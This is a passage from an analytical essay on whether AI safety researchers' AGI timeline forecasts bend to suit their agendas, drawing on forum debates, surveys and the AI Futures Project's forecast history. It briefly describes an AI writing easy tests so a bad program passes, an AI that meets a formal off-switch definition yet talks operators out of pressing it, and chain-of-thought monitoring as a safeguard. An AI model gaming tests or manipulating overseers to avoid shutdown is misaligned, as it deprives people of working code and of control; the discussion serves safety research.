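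His estimate moved in the direction that suited his field, but he had said at the start that his timelines depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen, and only years away after he talked to Daniel Kokotajlo. If he was right, a critic who looked only at his research agenda would miss a large influence on his forecast.

In the comments on *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, doubted short timelines because AI was so bad at running a vending machine or playing Pokémon. He said he would put at least 75% on short timelines if AI began to act competently, and agreed that completing realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours would change his mind. GPT-6 Astra has since passed that mark on METR's tasks. Those tasks are tidier than most real work, but Wyeth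 would now have to explain why they don't count.

### Handing unfinished theory to AI

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, defends theoretical research without disputing short timelines. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) accepts for the sake of argument that AGI is only years or months away, which means people won't finish the theory in time. But they may be able to use AIs as researchers for a while before AI becomes too powerful to control, and somebody will have to tell those AIs what to work on.

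An AI can pursue a line of research more reliably if people can describe it well, so even a hopelessly incomplete theory is useful in a prompt. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which alignment research matters, and that judgement is one of the things they worry about. Nesov concluded that researchers should make as much partial progress as they can before takeoff, especially in agent foundations and decision theory. Work on understanding or controlling today's models has more obvious short-term uses.

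Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, agreed that half a paper was better than none but guessed that short timelines still made this research about ten times less useful. He argued that it took time away from work on existing models or government policy, and that handing over a wrong theory might entrench bad ideas. He didn't show how he reached a factor of ten, but it is easy to get one. For example, there might be a 50% chance that AI can do this kind of theory while the results are still useful, then a 50% chance that someone with enough computing power asks it to, and then a 40% chance that people can trust or check the results. The chance of all three would be 10%.

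Other commenters doubted particular steps. Kabir Kumar said the plan assumed that an AI able to give this much help would have little agency of its own. Another, called Haiku, thought such an AI would be untrustworthy, and that safety research was too far behind to catch up when both sides had AI to help them. Haiku called the argument "cope", meaning that it made people feel better about what they were already doing. Charbel-Raphaël also asked whether people invested in theory had been looking for a reason to continue, and said the argument needed an objective assessment.

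Nikola Jurkovic's more practical objection was that someone who expects AI to finish the work should have different priorities from someone who expects people to finish it. AI companies may control the AIs doing the research, so he thought theorists need credibility with those companies and a widely accepted account of how the theory would help. He also thought they should prepare to supervise these AIs, and put off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easier. He admitted that these priorities could conflict, since an engineering-heavy project may be the best way to impress a company.

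Wentworth disagreed about the companies. He thought outsiders could use a leading model for their own theories as long as one company kept selling access, so theorists should instead learn how to work well with AI. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies would keep most of their computing power for themselves once AI could speed up their research. In his view, alignment also has to advance faster than AI's other abilities, and speeding up theory doesn't help if AI becomes dangerous before the theory is ready. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models if these became too useful for cyberattacks. If progress was fast enough, a 90-day lead could be as big as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

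### Wentworth's 18-month rule

Wentworth (2022) had already argued, in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, that theorists needn't worry much about timelines. He estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the best alignment idea available at any time would take at most about 18 months. If AGI is further off than that, researchers should be looking for better ideas, and it makes little difference whether they have 10 years or 100. For training new researchers, he put the threshold at about five years.

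Daniel Paleka objected that the date is a clue to what the first dangerous AI will look like, because one that comes soon will probably resemble today's models, and research on them will still apply. Wentworth agreed that this mattered, but said people should try to predict the type of AI directly. Another commenter, sudo, thought some projects, such as defining agency, were worth starting only if there was time to finish them. Wentworth replied that good foundational work solves problems shared by many approaches, so each advance should be useful before the theory is finished.

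jacob_cannell thought timing mattered more than this. Others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers were testing aircraft, and by then it was too late to influence the aeroplane by studying those principles. He thought that if AGI was less than ten years away, nearly all the early theory that would shape it already existed. With less than five years left, a researcher might do best to become an engineer.

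A rule under which the date hardly matters is convenient for a theorist. But it also gives Wentworth less reason to skew his timeline, because his work doesn't depend on that timeline. He published the rule in August 2022, before ChatGPT and well before the recent forecasts of AGI within a year or two, so it wasn't a response to them.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is 18 months from December 2026. By automated coding he means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November the group said it expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027. Anyone who accepts both these forecasts and Wentworth's rule should be getting the best existing idea ready for use.

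In his 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth said that if timelines were short, he would hand some of the work to AI. He still expected human understanding to be the main constraint, because people would have to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. He therefore planned to keep working mostly on foundations "until very late in the game". This may be consistent with the 18-month rule, but he gave no date or milestone, so outsiders can't tell when he would think it was late enough to stop.

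### Bent beliefs and replaced justifications

Suppose new evidence persuades most informed people that AGI will arrive around 2031. If Cedar's director finds fault with all of it and stays at 2060, the director has distorted the estimate to protect the agenda. If the director moves to 2031 but announces that Cedar's unfinished theorems will now guide AI mathematicians, the estimate is honest, but the director has replaced the justification for the agenda.

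Cedar's forecast is unreliable if the director bent their belief about timelines to suit the agenda. If the director only replaced the justification for the agenda, the AGI forecast is as trustworthy as before, but a donor should look hard at the new reason for funding Cedar. Charbel-Raphaël's question to Nesov was about a replaced justification. Nesov had conceded the short timeline, so even if wishful thinking lay behind his argument, it hadn't affected his timeline estimate.

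People sometimes find a good reason late, so a replacement justification isn't always bad. The danger comes from searching until one looks convincing. Suppose Cedar's staff consider ten justifications, all wrong, and each has a 10% chance of looking convincing anyway. The chance that at least one looks convincing is about 65%. An outsider who hears only that one will overestimate how good it is.

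Theorists have offered at least four defences of long-horizon work. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably time for it, Wentworth thinks the date hardly matters, and Nesov thinks AI can finish it. David Manheim, replying to Nesov, said that superintelligence might still be far off even if something close to AGI comes soon, and that aligning the earlier system wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of aligning superintelligence. These defences could all be sound, but their variety has the same possible explanations that Benson-Tilsen gave for the many different reasons he heard for expecting AGI soon. He thought that the conclusion might be very well supported, that he might have talked to a heavily selected group, or that people might believe it for some other reason and be rationalising.

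When theorists change their agenda, it suggests that the field doesn't always find a way to carry on. The clearest example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the best-known advocate of agent foundations, who came to think there was too little time for it to make much difference and turned to warning the public. Duleba did the opposite, taking up theory in 2026 as other people's forecasts were getting shorter. Demski thought short timelines were more likely than not but was still trying out new mathematics.

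Theorists with short timelines don't seem especially rare, and fewer people seem to have publicly left theory because of timelines than have publicly defended it. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from a handful of people who mostly write on one website. People who stay in a doubtful field also have a reason to publish a defence, while those who leave may just start writing about something else.

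### Did the daily work change?

Jurkovic's point suggests a way to check a justification that has replaced an earlier one. If theorists expect to hand their work to AI, they should be working differently now. They might write up open problems so that a newcomer could take them on, with a test for recognising a good answer, or study what current models get wrong. If they work exactly as they did when they expected to finish the theory themselves, the new justification probably isn't guiding the work.

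In an invented example, a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that Cedar's hand-over plan is only an excuse. The chance that the daily work has changed is 80% if the plan is sincere and 30% if it is an excuse. Finding no change would raise the critic's suspicion to about 78%, while finding a change would lower it to about 27%.

A critic should first ask what changes the theorist's own version of the plan requires. Wentworth doesn't think theorists need to win over AI companies, so his failure to do that wouldn't be evidence against him. He thinks theorists should be learning to use AI well and getting better at judging its work. Duleba's months of study are consistent with that, but they would also be consistent with a plan that didn't involve AI.

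One alignment researcher, commenting on *METR's 14h 50% Horizon Impacts The Economy More Than ASI*, seems to pass the check easily. The researcher had been saving rough sketches of alignment projects until AI could help with them, and had tried every new Gemini and Claude model on them since Claude 3 Opus. The researcher said this began to work with Claude Opus 4.6, which still made many errors and couldn't complete a project alone, but made the work dramatically faster. This is one person's account, and the projects may not have been theoretical, but it is a practical example of preparing for a hand-over.

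### Theorems and definitions

When Nesov wrote his post in April 2025, it was unclear whether AI would soon be able to do difficult mathematical research. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that mathematical discovery had sped up somewhat, though the speed-up was hard to measure, and warned that AI companies might have undisclosed results. The next month, OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and AI proved more long-standing conjectures that autumn. This part of the hand-over argument now looks very strong, because an AI that can solve such problems can probably prove most of the theorems that agent foundations researchers know how to state.

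But researchers in agent foundations often don't know which statement to prove. Mathematicians had agreed on the wording of the prize problem in 2000, and a computer could check the proof. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar strength in software engineering, where AI has completed jobs that would take people months or years, provided the results were easy to check. In agent foundations, a correct proof can still be useless to engineers because it uses the wrong definition.

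Suppose Cedar wants an AI that accepts being switched off, and defines this as an AI that never makes its off switch less likely to work. An AI mathematician then proves that a certain design meets the definition, and a proof checker accepts the proof. But an AI of that design could still talk its operators out of ever pressing the switch, and only someone who understood what Cedar wanted would notice the problem. Wentworth expects this kind of judgement to remain scarce.

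AI can help with definitions too. It could work out the consequences of a hundred candidate definitions in a day and show that ninety of them allow something absurd, which might take a human mathematician years. People would still have to recognise which results were absurd and choose among the ten definitions that remained. They would need time for this, while the same AI would be speeding up the research that makes AI more powerful.

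These results should change how theorists spend their days, which makes the check on daily work easier to apply. Since AI can prove theorems quickly, a theorist who plans to hand work over to it has reason to shift time from writing proofs to deciding what is worth proving. If Cedar's mathematicians still spend most of their time on proofs, they probably aren't preparing for a hand-over.

The results also bear on Benson-Tilsen's forecast. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* he predicted that language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own in the next few years, or come up with many concepts that mathematicians find interesting. The first prediction now looks doubtful. He said his timelines would really shorten if AI created interesting new concepts, and a solution to a famous problem doesn't necessarily contain one. If mathematicians start building their own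 theories on concepts that AI invented, he will have the evidence he asked for, and theorists will have better grounds for trusting AI with their definitions.

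## Near-term empirical work and short timelines

Short timelines make much theoretical research look too slow, but they suit groups like Harbour that experiment on today's AI models. If AGI arrives in 2029, it will probably resemble the models Harbour has studied, and AI companies can use Harbour's results in time. If it arrives in 2045, it may work in a way nobody has thought of yet. In early 2017, nobody had published the transformer, the network design that today's language models use.

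The value of reading an AI's reasoning as a safeguard depends heavily on the date. Language models work through hard problems in writing, so people or other AIs can check the text for signs of a harmful plan. Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, and a later layer can't send anything back to an earlier one unless the model writes it down. Reasoning that takes many steps therefore has to appear in the text. People can read it because models learn to reason mostly from human writing.

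Shah thought this would last for some time, because chips are most efficient at the parallel calculations that transformers do. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, his median guess was another four or five years, or until about 2030. Work on reading AI's reasoning should therefore be much more valuable if AGI comes before then than if it comes a decade later.

Other experiments depend less on when advanced AI arrives. Shah's team showed how to keep a model from learning to cheat in two steps. For instance, a model might write easy tests for a program and then write a bad program that passes them. Ordinary training can reinforce writing easy tests because it leads to success later. The team instead rewarded each step according to how good it looked to an overseer, so the model wasn't rewarded for writing easy tests just because the program later passed them. This could help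 with any AI that learns long tasks by trial and error, whenever somebody builds it.

### Google DeepMind states its assumptions

Most groups don't explain how their plans depend on their timelines, but Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan and the beliefs behind it in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They were highly uncertain about when powerful AI would arrive, but found it plausible by 2030. They defined powerful AI as a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because it might come so soon, they wanted an "anytime" approach of safeguards that developers could quickly add to their existing methods. They accepted that more foundational research might bring greater safety benefits, but left it out of the plan because it could take many years.

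They also assumed that developers would keep improving AI in the current way, by combining learning and search with more computing power and data and better algorithms. They said that if progress stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but so would the danger. If a different approach to AI took over, they said, they would have to rethink many of their plans from the start.

This openness lets outsiders see which assumptions the plan depends on and notice if they stop being true. It also makes it easier to notice if one justification is swapped for another. If Google DeepMind one day decided that AGI was 20 years away and still left out foundational research, it would need a new reason for leaving it out.

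But people can state a motivated belief as openly as any other. The assumption that current methods will last is convenient for a company that has invested heavily in them. Shah and colleagues cite such investments as evidence for the assumption, arguing that developers won't want to lose the value of what they've built by changing course. That is a fair reason to expect current methods to last, but it also makes me wonder how impartially a developer would judge the question. Shah and colleagues were candid that they limited their evidence on this point to the years up to 2030 partly because they couldn't make well-informed estimates beyond that. But this means they planned for the years they could estimate well, which may not be the years when AGI is most likely.

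"Plausible by 2030" is also too vague to score. People who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 5% and at 60% could both agree with it, and neither would be proved wrong if 2030 passed without AGI. But a weak claim leaves less room for bias than a precise date, and the plan doesn't depend on a stronger one.

Shah and colleagues didn't choose every convenient assumption. A slow takeoff would suit their work best, as it would Harbour's. In Google DeepMind's plan, they assume that AI won't suddenly become far more capable without a large increase in computing power or research effort. But they allow that automated research could make those increases happen very quickly, leaving people little time to react.

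Shah, speaking only for himself, told 80,000 Hours that he expected such an acceleration later than many people do. He compared an AI that writes superb code to a microscope, saying that scientists invent useful tools all the time and progress usually continues at its old pace. Shah therefore doubts one of the main arguments for short timelines, although he was lead author on a plan built to be ready for them.

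### Planning for a future that probably won't happen

It can be rational to plan for a future one thinks unlikely, as Open Philanthropy's staff said they had done. The weight a scenario deserves is its probability multiplied by its leverage. If short timelines have probability *p*, and an effort does *L* times as much good in them as in longer ones, their share of the total weight is

*pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*).

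Suppose Harbour gives AGI by 2028 a 25% chance and thinks its work would do four times as much good in that case. The short timeline has a weight of 0.25 × 4 = 1, and everything later has a weight of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The short timeline therefore gets 1/1.75, or about 57%, of the total weight.

| Probability of a short timeline | Half the leverage | Twice the leverage | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
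| 10% | 5% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 25% | 14% | 40% | 57% | 77% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 80% | 91% |

If Harbour can do only one project, it should design it for 2028, even though it thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of that year. If it can divide its effort, and each doubling of effort within a scenario adds the same amount of good, it should put 57% of its effort into the short timeline and 43% into the rest.

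This is the main innocent explanation for groups whose plans assume an earlier date than the evidence seems to support. But estimates of leverage can be biased too, and nobody is likely to catch the error. If Harbour raised its estimate of the leverage from four to ten, the short timeline's share would rise from 57% to 77%. Harbour would have to raise its probability of a short timeline from 25% to about 45% to get the same result. Once AGI arrives, people can judge whether a forecast was reasonable, at least when it is combined with many others, but nobody will ever observe how much good Harbour's work would have done if AGI had come at a different time. A group under pressure to justify its agenda may therefore keep an honest forecast and exaggerate the leverage.

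### From "we plan for 2028" to "we expect 2028"

A group whose initial calculation is honest can still distort its forecast if its staff mistake the plan for a prediction. They may then count the leverage of near-term work twice, first in choosing to plan for short timelines and again in estimating how likely those timelines are.

Harbour's founders think the odds of AGI by 2028 are 1 to 3. They also think work on short timelines does four times as much good, so they multiply by four to get weights of 4 to 3 and put 57% of the budget into projects for 2028. A new manager mistakes the 57% for the founders' forecast and applies the same multiplier again, getting weights of 16 to 3, or 84%. If the next manager repeats the mistake, the weights become 64 to 3, or 96%. Harbour would then be planning almost entirely for 2028, even though no one had received new evidence about AI.

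Few people would do this arithmetic, but the same thing can happen in conversation. A strategy paper begins with "if AGI arrives by 2028" and has changed "if" to "when" by the last page. The fundraiser leaves out the probability because it weakens the appeal. Staff turn down any project that takes three years and tell officials that AGI is due in 2028. If it hasn't arrived by 2029, those officials will reasonably conclude that Harbour was wrong, though its founders never made the prediction.

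Harbour could guard against this by stating the probability and the leverage separately in every plan. If its records of individual forecasts show the founders at 25% and recent recruits at 70%, the recruits have probably taken the plan as a forecast. It would also help to ask what the lab will do in January 2029 if AGI hasn't arrived, and founders who thought this the most likely outcome should have an answer.

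### Different work suits different dates

The arithmetic doesn't show whether short timelines have more leverage. Forethought found that this depends on what a person is trying to achieve and what they have to offer.

It considered two goals. One is to prevent AI from taking over, and the value of this work is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other is to make that future better, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power, and the value of this work is the improvement multiplied by the chance that humanity avoids an AI takeover. So people working to prevent AI takeover should favour timelines on which the future is otherwise likely to go well, and people improving the future should favour timelines on which humans probably stay in control.

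| Contribution | When AI research becomes fully automated, if leverage is highest | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work against takeover by experienced people | Early in the next 2–10 years | The risk is higher and fewer others are working on it |
| Money for work against takeover | Later in the next 2–10 years | New projects need time to absorb large sums |
| Improving a future without takeover | After more than 10 years | Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover |

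The money and people available can also grow in the meantime. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year, which would increase its resources two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. Funders may later be able to hire AI workers too, which would let them spend far more without having to find and train people. But governments and other donors would probably also be spending more on the problem by then, leaving fewer good opportunities.

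Two Forethought researchers then estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable). Each multiplied together the chances of avoiding several other disasters, such as extreme concentration of power. For full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045, one got 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and the other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both estimates were highest for 2035. By their figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

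This makes Harbour's fourfold leverage harder to justify. If its long-timeline scenario resembled Forethought's 2035 scenario, Harbour would have to reduce the risk five or six times as much on the short timeline, because the future it was protecting would be worth less.

The numbers are guesses, and the two researchers' figures differ by a factor of three to five. One researcher's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, though this doesn't change the order of the timelines. The two researchers first expected the longest timeline to have the best future, but changed their minds, largely because they thought a later date would give China more influence. They admitted that they could easily have reached a different order on another day. Forethought works on improving the future as well as on preventing takeover, so its conclusion implies that some of its own work would matter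 less if AGI came soon. That is some evidence that Forethought didn't choose figures to suit itself, but it isn't evidence that the figures are right.

### The debate over "broad timelines"

Toby Ord thinks many people concerned about AI have gone beyond hedging against an early arrival and may be betting on one. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues that expert disagreement should leave everyone with a very wide range of dates. Ord's own median was 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He was forecasting AI that was doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong.

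Ord gave this about a one-in-five chance of happening within five years. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, so he used to think there was no time for another one. But by his forecast, the book would keep 80% of its expected value. A project that takes ten years might lose more of its value, but if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the best quick project, it is still the better choice. Ord guessed that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

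Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to use AI safely even when it may be working against its users, replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He thought work on short timelines had more leverage because fewer people were doing it, the danger was greater, and the world would have changed less, so it would be easier to know what to aim for. He also thought such work would usually remain useful if AGI came later, while work aimed at long timelines would transfer less well to short ones.

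Greenblatt's last argument for leverage was psychological. In his view, people aiming at a short timeline find it easier to think in "near mode", that is, concretely and about things close at hand. He expected this to help in several ways, mostly by reducing cognitive biases. He may well be right, since a researcher who has to protect next year's model is less likely to spend months on a vague plan and will soon find out if the plan fails.

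The near-mode argument is still the one most likely to lead people who plan for short timelines to believe in them. A person can calculate that early AGI is neglected without feeling that it is close, but the benefits of near mode may depend on that feeling. Someone who spends every day imagining AGI in 2028 in detail will probably find it easier to believe in. Greenblatt's research also suits short timelines, so both his probabilities and his estimate of leverage match his agenda. In his favour, he stated the two separately, so readers can reject one and accept the other.

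Greenblatt also noted that his stated probabilities lean towards what he would think without deferring to others, so that people don't copy one another's estimates. If he took other experts' views into account, his range would be wider and his median somewhat later.

Fear of regret can distort the choice of projects in the same direction. In a July 2026 interview, Ord said that people dread spending years on something that AI suddenly makes pointless. He thought this led them to reject good long projects, even though feeling foolish afterwards wouldn't show that the decision was wrong. He proposed that individuals specialise and that the community as a whole cover every plausible period.

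The two men disagree less about strategy than it first seems. If both assumed that short-timeline work had four times the leverage, it would get half the weight under Ord's 20% chance within five years and 80% under Greenblatt's 50%. The comparison is rough because they were forecasting different events. Greenblatt also thought the best objection to his view was that many people should instead work on improving the future, which might have more leverage on long timelines. Forethought had reached the same conclusion about leverage.

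Other readers disputed the facts behind the debate. One thought people were preparing badly for early AGI because they were writing research reports on problems other than alignment that wouldn't be solved in time. Another doubted Greenblatt's claim that planning for short timelines does little harm if AGI comes late, because AI companies use the possibility of early AGI to justify advancing the technology. An advocate of human genetic enhancement had heard several funders say AGI was coming too soon for that work to matter. If enhancement takes 20 years, a 90% chance of AGI by then leaves the work with 10% of its value, while a 40% chance leaves it with 60%. Funders who treat a planning date as a forecast could reject such projects without good reason.

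### What 59 AI safety leaders said

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people due to attend its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders and thinkers working on the greatest risks to humanity. It published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted it. This included physical work, and some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone.

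| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance (48 answers) | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

About 22% of respondents put at least even odds on AGI by 2030, and 73% on AGI by 2035. These answers may already be out of date. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says that he recorded a video early in the year about why experts' timelines had lengthened, and that opinion began to shift back before he published it.

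Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to think the risk was higher, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. If the 59 respondents were a random sample from a larger group, the correlation in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero. It would also be reasonable to expect more risk from an earlier AGI, because there would be less time to prepare.

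The organisers also asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The risk of people using AI to take over scored highest, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. The risk of AI itself taking over scored −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this second risk, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards fewer.

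Respondents' timelines seem to match their preferred work in that split, since people with short timelines favoured the work that short timelines make urgent. Forethought's analysis would justify some of the split, but not all of it, because many respondents with later dates still expected AGI within ten years.

### Who attended, and how they read the question

One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, then given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, including several that promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover. The commenter argued that presenting the answers as the views of AI safety leaders would amplify opinions that were already dominant, and guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had determined which memos were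 most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

Another critic listed five schools of thought that the description left out, including MIRI's, the campaign to pause AI and academic machine learning. An attendee thought that about half of them were decently represented. A third commenter, titotal, pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, which is another example of self-selection.

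The summit answers do cover a narrow range, with half of the median dates falling between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the corresponding range for full automation was about 2045 to some year after 2120, by one commenter's reading of the graph. The two surveys asked different people about different levels of AI, and similar medians don't mean that each person was confident. Even so, the summit group disagreed too little for its answers to be of much use in studying the causes of disagreement.

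The question about resources was ambiguous too. Some people may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more money for one risk meant less for another. Others may have thought funding should grow in every area. Suppose two respondents both want funding for work on human takeover to grow fastest and work on AI takeover to stay important. The one imagining a growing budget might answer +2 for human takeover and +1 for AI takeover, while the one imagining a fixed budget might answer +1 and −1. They would seem to disagree about whether work on AI takeover deserves more money, despite having the same priorities. If people with short timelines more often imagined a growing budget, perhaps because they felt everything was urgent, this could explain some of the split between the groups.

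### Which way does the cause run?

Even a perfect sample wouldn't show why timelines and priorities were correlated. Timelines could shape priorities or the reverse, or friends and shared evidence could shape both. All three would produce the same split in a one-time survey, and they are especially hard to distinguish if the survey doesn't compare people's answers with what they believed before they chose their work.

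Shah said that Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety, and that nearly all of them named some advance in AI's abilities. This only weakly suggests that evidence changed their minds, since people who had changed their minds to suit their jobs would probably also credit the evidence.

Some people outside AI safety also expect short timelines. In IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Their careers don't depend on alignment research, so a wish to justify it probably doesn't explain their answers. But security professionals may have their own reasons to take a new threat seriously, and may have got their dates from AI companies or safety groups.

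### A survey that could tell

A better study would begin before people choose their work. Several fellowship programmes could ask every applicant for the probability of AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2045, using one written definition of AGI, and give the answers to a third party. Some applicants would be equally happy to run experiments on current models or to start a project that takes a decade to produce results. The programmes could assign these applicants to one or the other by lottery, then ask for their probabilities again after one year and after two.

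The original answers of applicants who did have a preference would show how strongly timelines influence the choice of work. The lottery would test whether the work influences timelines. If the two groups started with the same average and the group doing experiments later expected AGI sooner, self-selection couldn't be the reason, so something about the work or the people around it must have changed their minds.

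The experimenters might be learning something from their work, so both groups should also forecast milestones due within a year. If the experimenters' forecasts become earlier and more accurate than the other group's, they have probably learned something, but if their forecasts become earlier and less accurate, bias is a better explanation. Seating some members of both groups in the same office would help to separate the influence of the work from that of colleagues.

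If changes in a person's probability of AGI by 2035 typically vary by about 20 percentage points over a year, the study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 5 points. With 30 in each, roughly the size of the summit survey, it could reliably detect only an average effect of about 15 points or more.

Researchers can't assign established leaders to new careers, but they could run short experiments on them. They could give half the leaders the best evidence for early AGI and the other half the best evidence for late AGI, then ask each leader to divide 100 points among the risks. Everyone would have the same fixed budget, so any average difference between the halves would show how much timelines affect priorities.

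To test whether defending a project shifts people's timelines, researchers could ask half of a group to write the best case for funding a two-year project and the other half the best case for a twenty-year one, then ask everyone for their timelines. If an hour of writing moved estimates towards the date that suited the assigned project, the possible effect of defending a real project for ten years would be a serious concern. Finding no effect would be only mildly reassuring, because the writers' salaries and reputations wouldn't depend on the project.

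## The AI Futures Project and forecasts that moved both ways

A series of dated forecasts from the same people can show how they respond to news, which a one-time survey can't. The AI Futures Project has published such a series, going back to 2018. The group became known for a scenario set in 2027. It then spent most of a year moving its forecast dates later, and in 2026 moved them sharply earlier.

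The AI Futures Project is a non-profit funded entirely by donations and grants (EA Crux Project, *AI Futures Project*). In April 2025 its leader, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which an AI company automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said that they weren't recommending anything and were aiming for predictive accuracy.

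### What the group could gain from short timelines

The story brought the AI Futures Project an influential audience. The group has run a role-playing exercise about the arrival of AGI more than 30 times, with players including congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These people would have less reason to attend, and donors less reason to give, if AGI were decades away. In November 2026 the group called for an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, which is much easier to justify if the danger is a year away.

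The AI Futures Project also has reasons to want its forecasts to be right. It offers bets to people who disagree with them and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. The group will also look foolish if 2027 passes without the events described in its best-known work, AI 2027, so its incentive to forecast later dates grows as that year approaches.

When the story was published, its timeline was faster than its authors' medians. Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the authors kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The others had later medians, and Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile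 fast scenario. Many readers took it as a prediction for 2027 anyway, much as Harbour's staff might mistake a planning date for a forecast.

### The forecasts and the reasons for them

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median forecasts up to January 2026. The later rows in the table below come from the group's updates. "Top-expert AI" is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last rows are for a superhuman AI researcher, which is an earlier milestone, so they aren't directly comparable with the rows above them.

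**Kokotajlo**

| Date | Median | Event | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Machines match human intelligence | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Human-level machine intelligence | None recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | AI "point of no return" | None recorded |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI | None recorded, but he had joined OpenAI |
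| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | No change |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | An argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt after GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | AGI | Progress slower than in the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Top-expert AI | None recorded, but the group had a new model |
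| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Top-expert AI | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher | New measures of progress |
| November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | METR's report on Anthropic |

**Lifland**

| Date | Median | Event | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2060 | Transformative AI | – |
| July 2022 | About 2050 | Transformative AI | He had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
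| January 2024 | 2038 | AGI | Probably GPT-4 and other fast progress |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | AGI | Partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | AGI | Early results from the scenario's model, and AI's scores on research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Top-expert AI | Final results from that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | AGI | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers |
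| November 2025 | 2035 | AGI | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Top-expert AI | Adjustments to the new model's results |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Top-expert AI | Faster progress in coding |
| November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | METR's report on Anthropic |

Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's first two medians from the probabilities Kokotajlo gave for 2040, and has forgotten some of his own reasons. The list also gives two dates for Kokotajlo's arrival at OpenAI, early and late 2022, so it is unclear whether his median fell from 2029 to 2027 before or after he joined.

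The medians conceal enormous uncertainty. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

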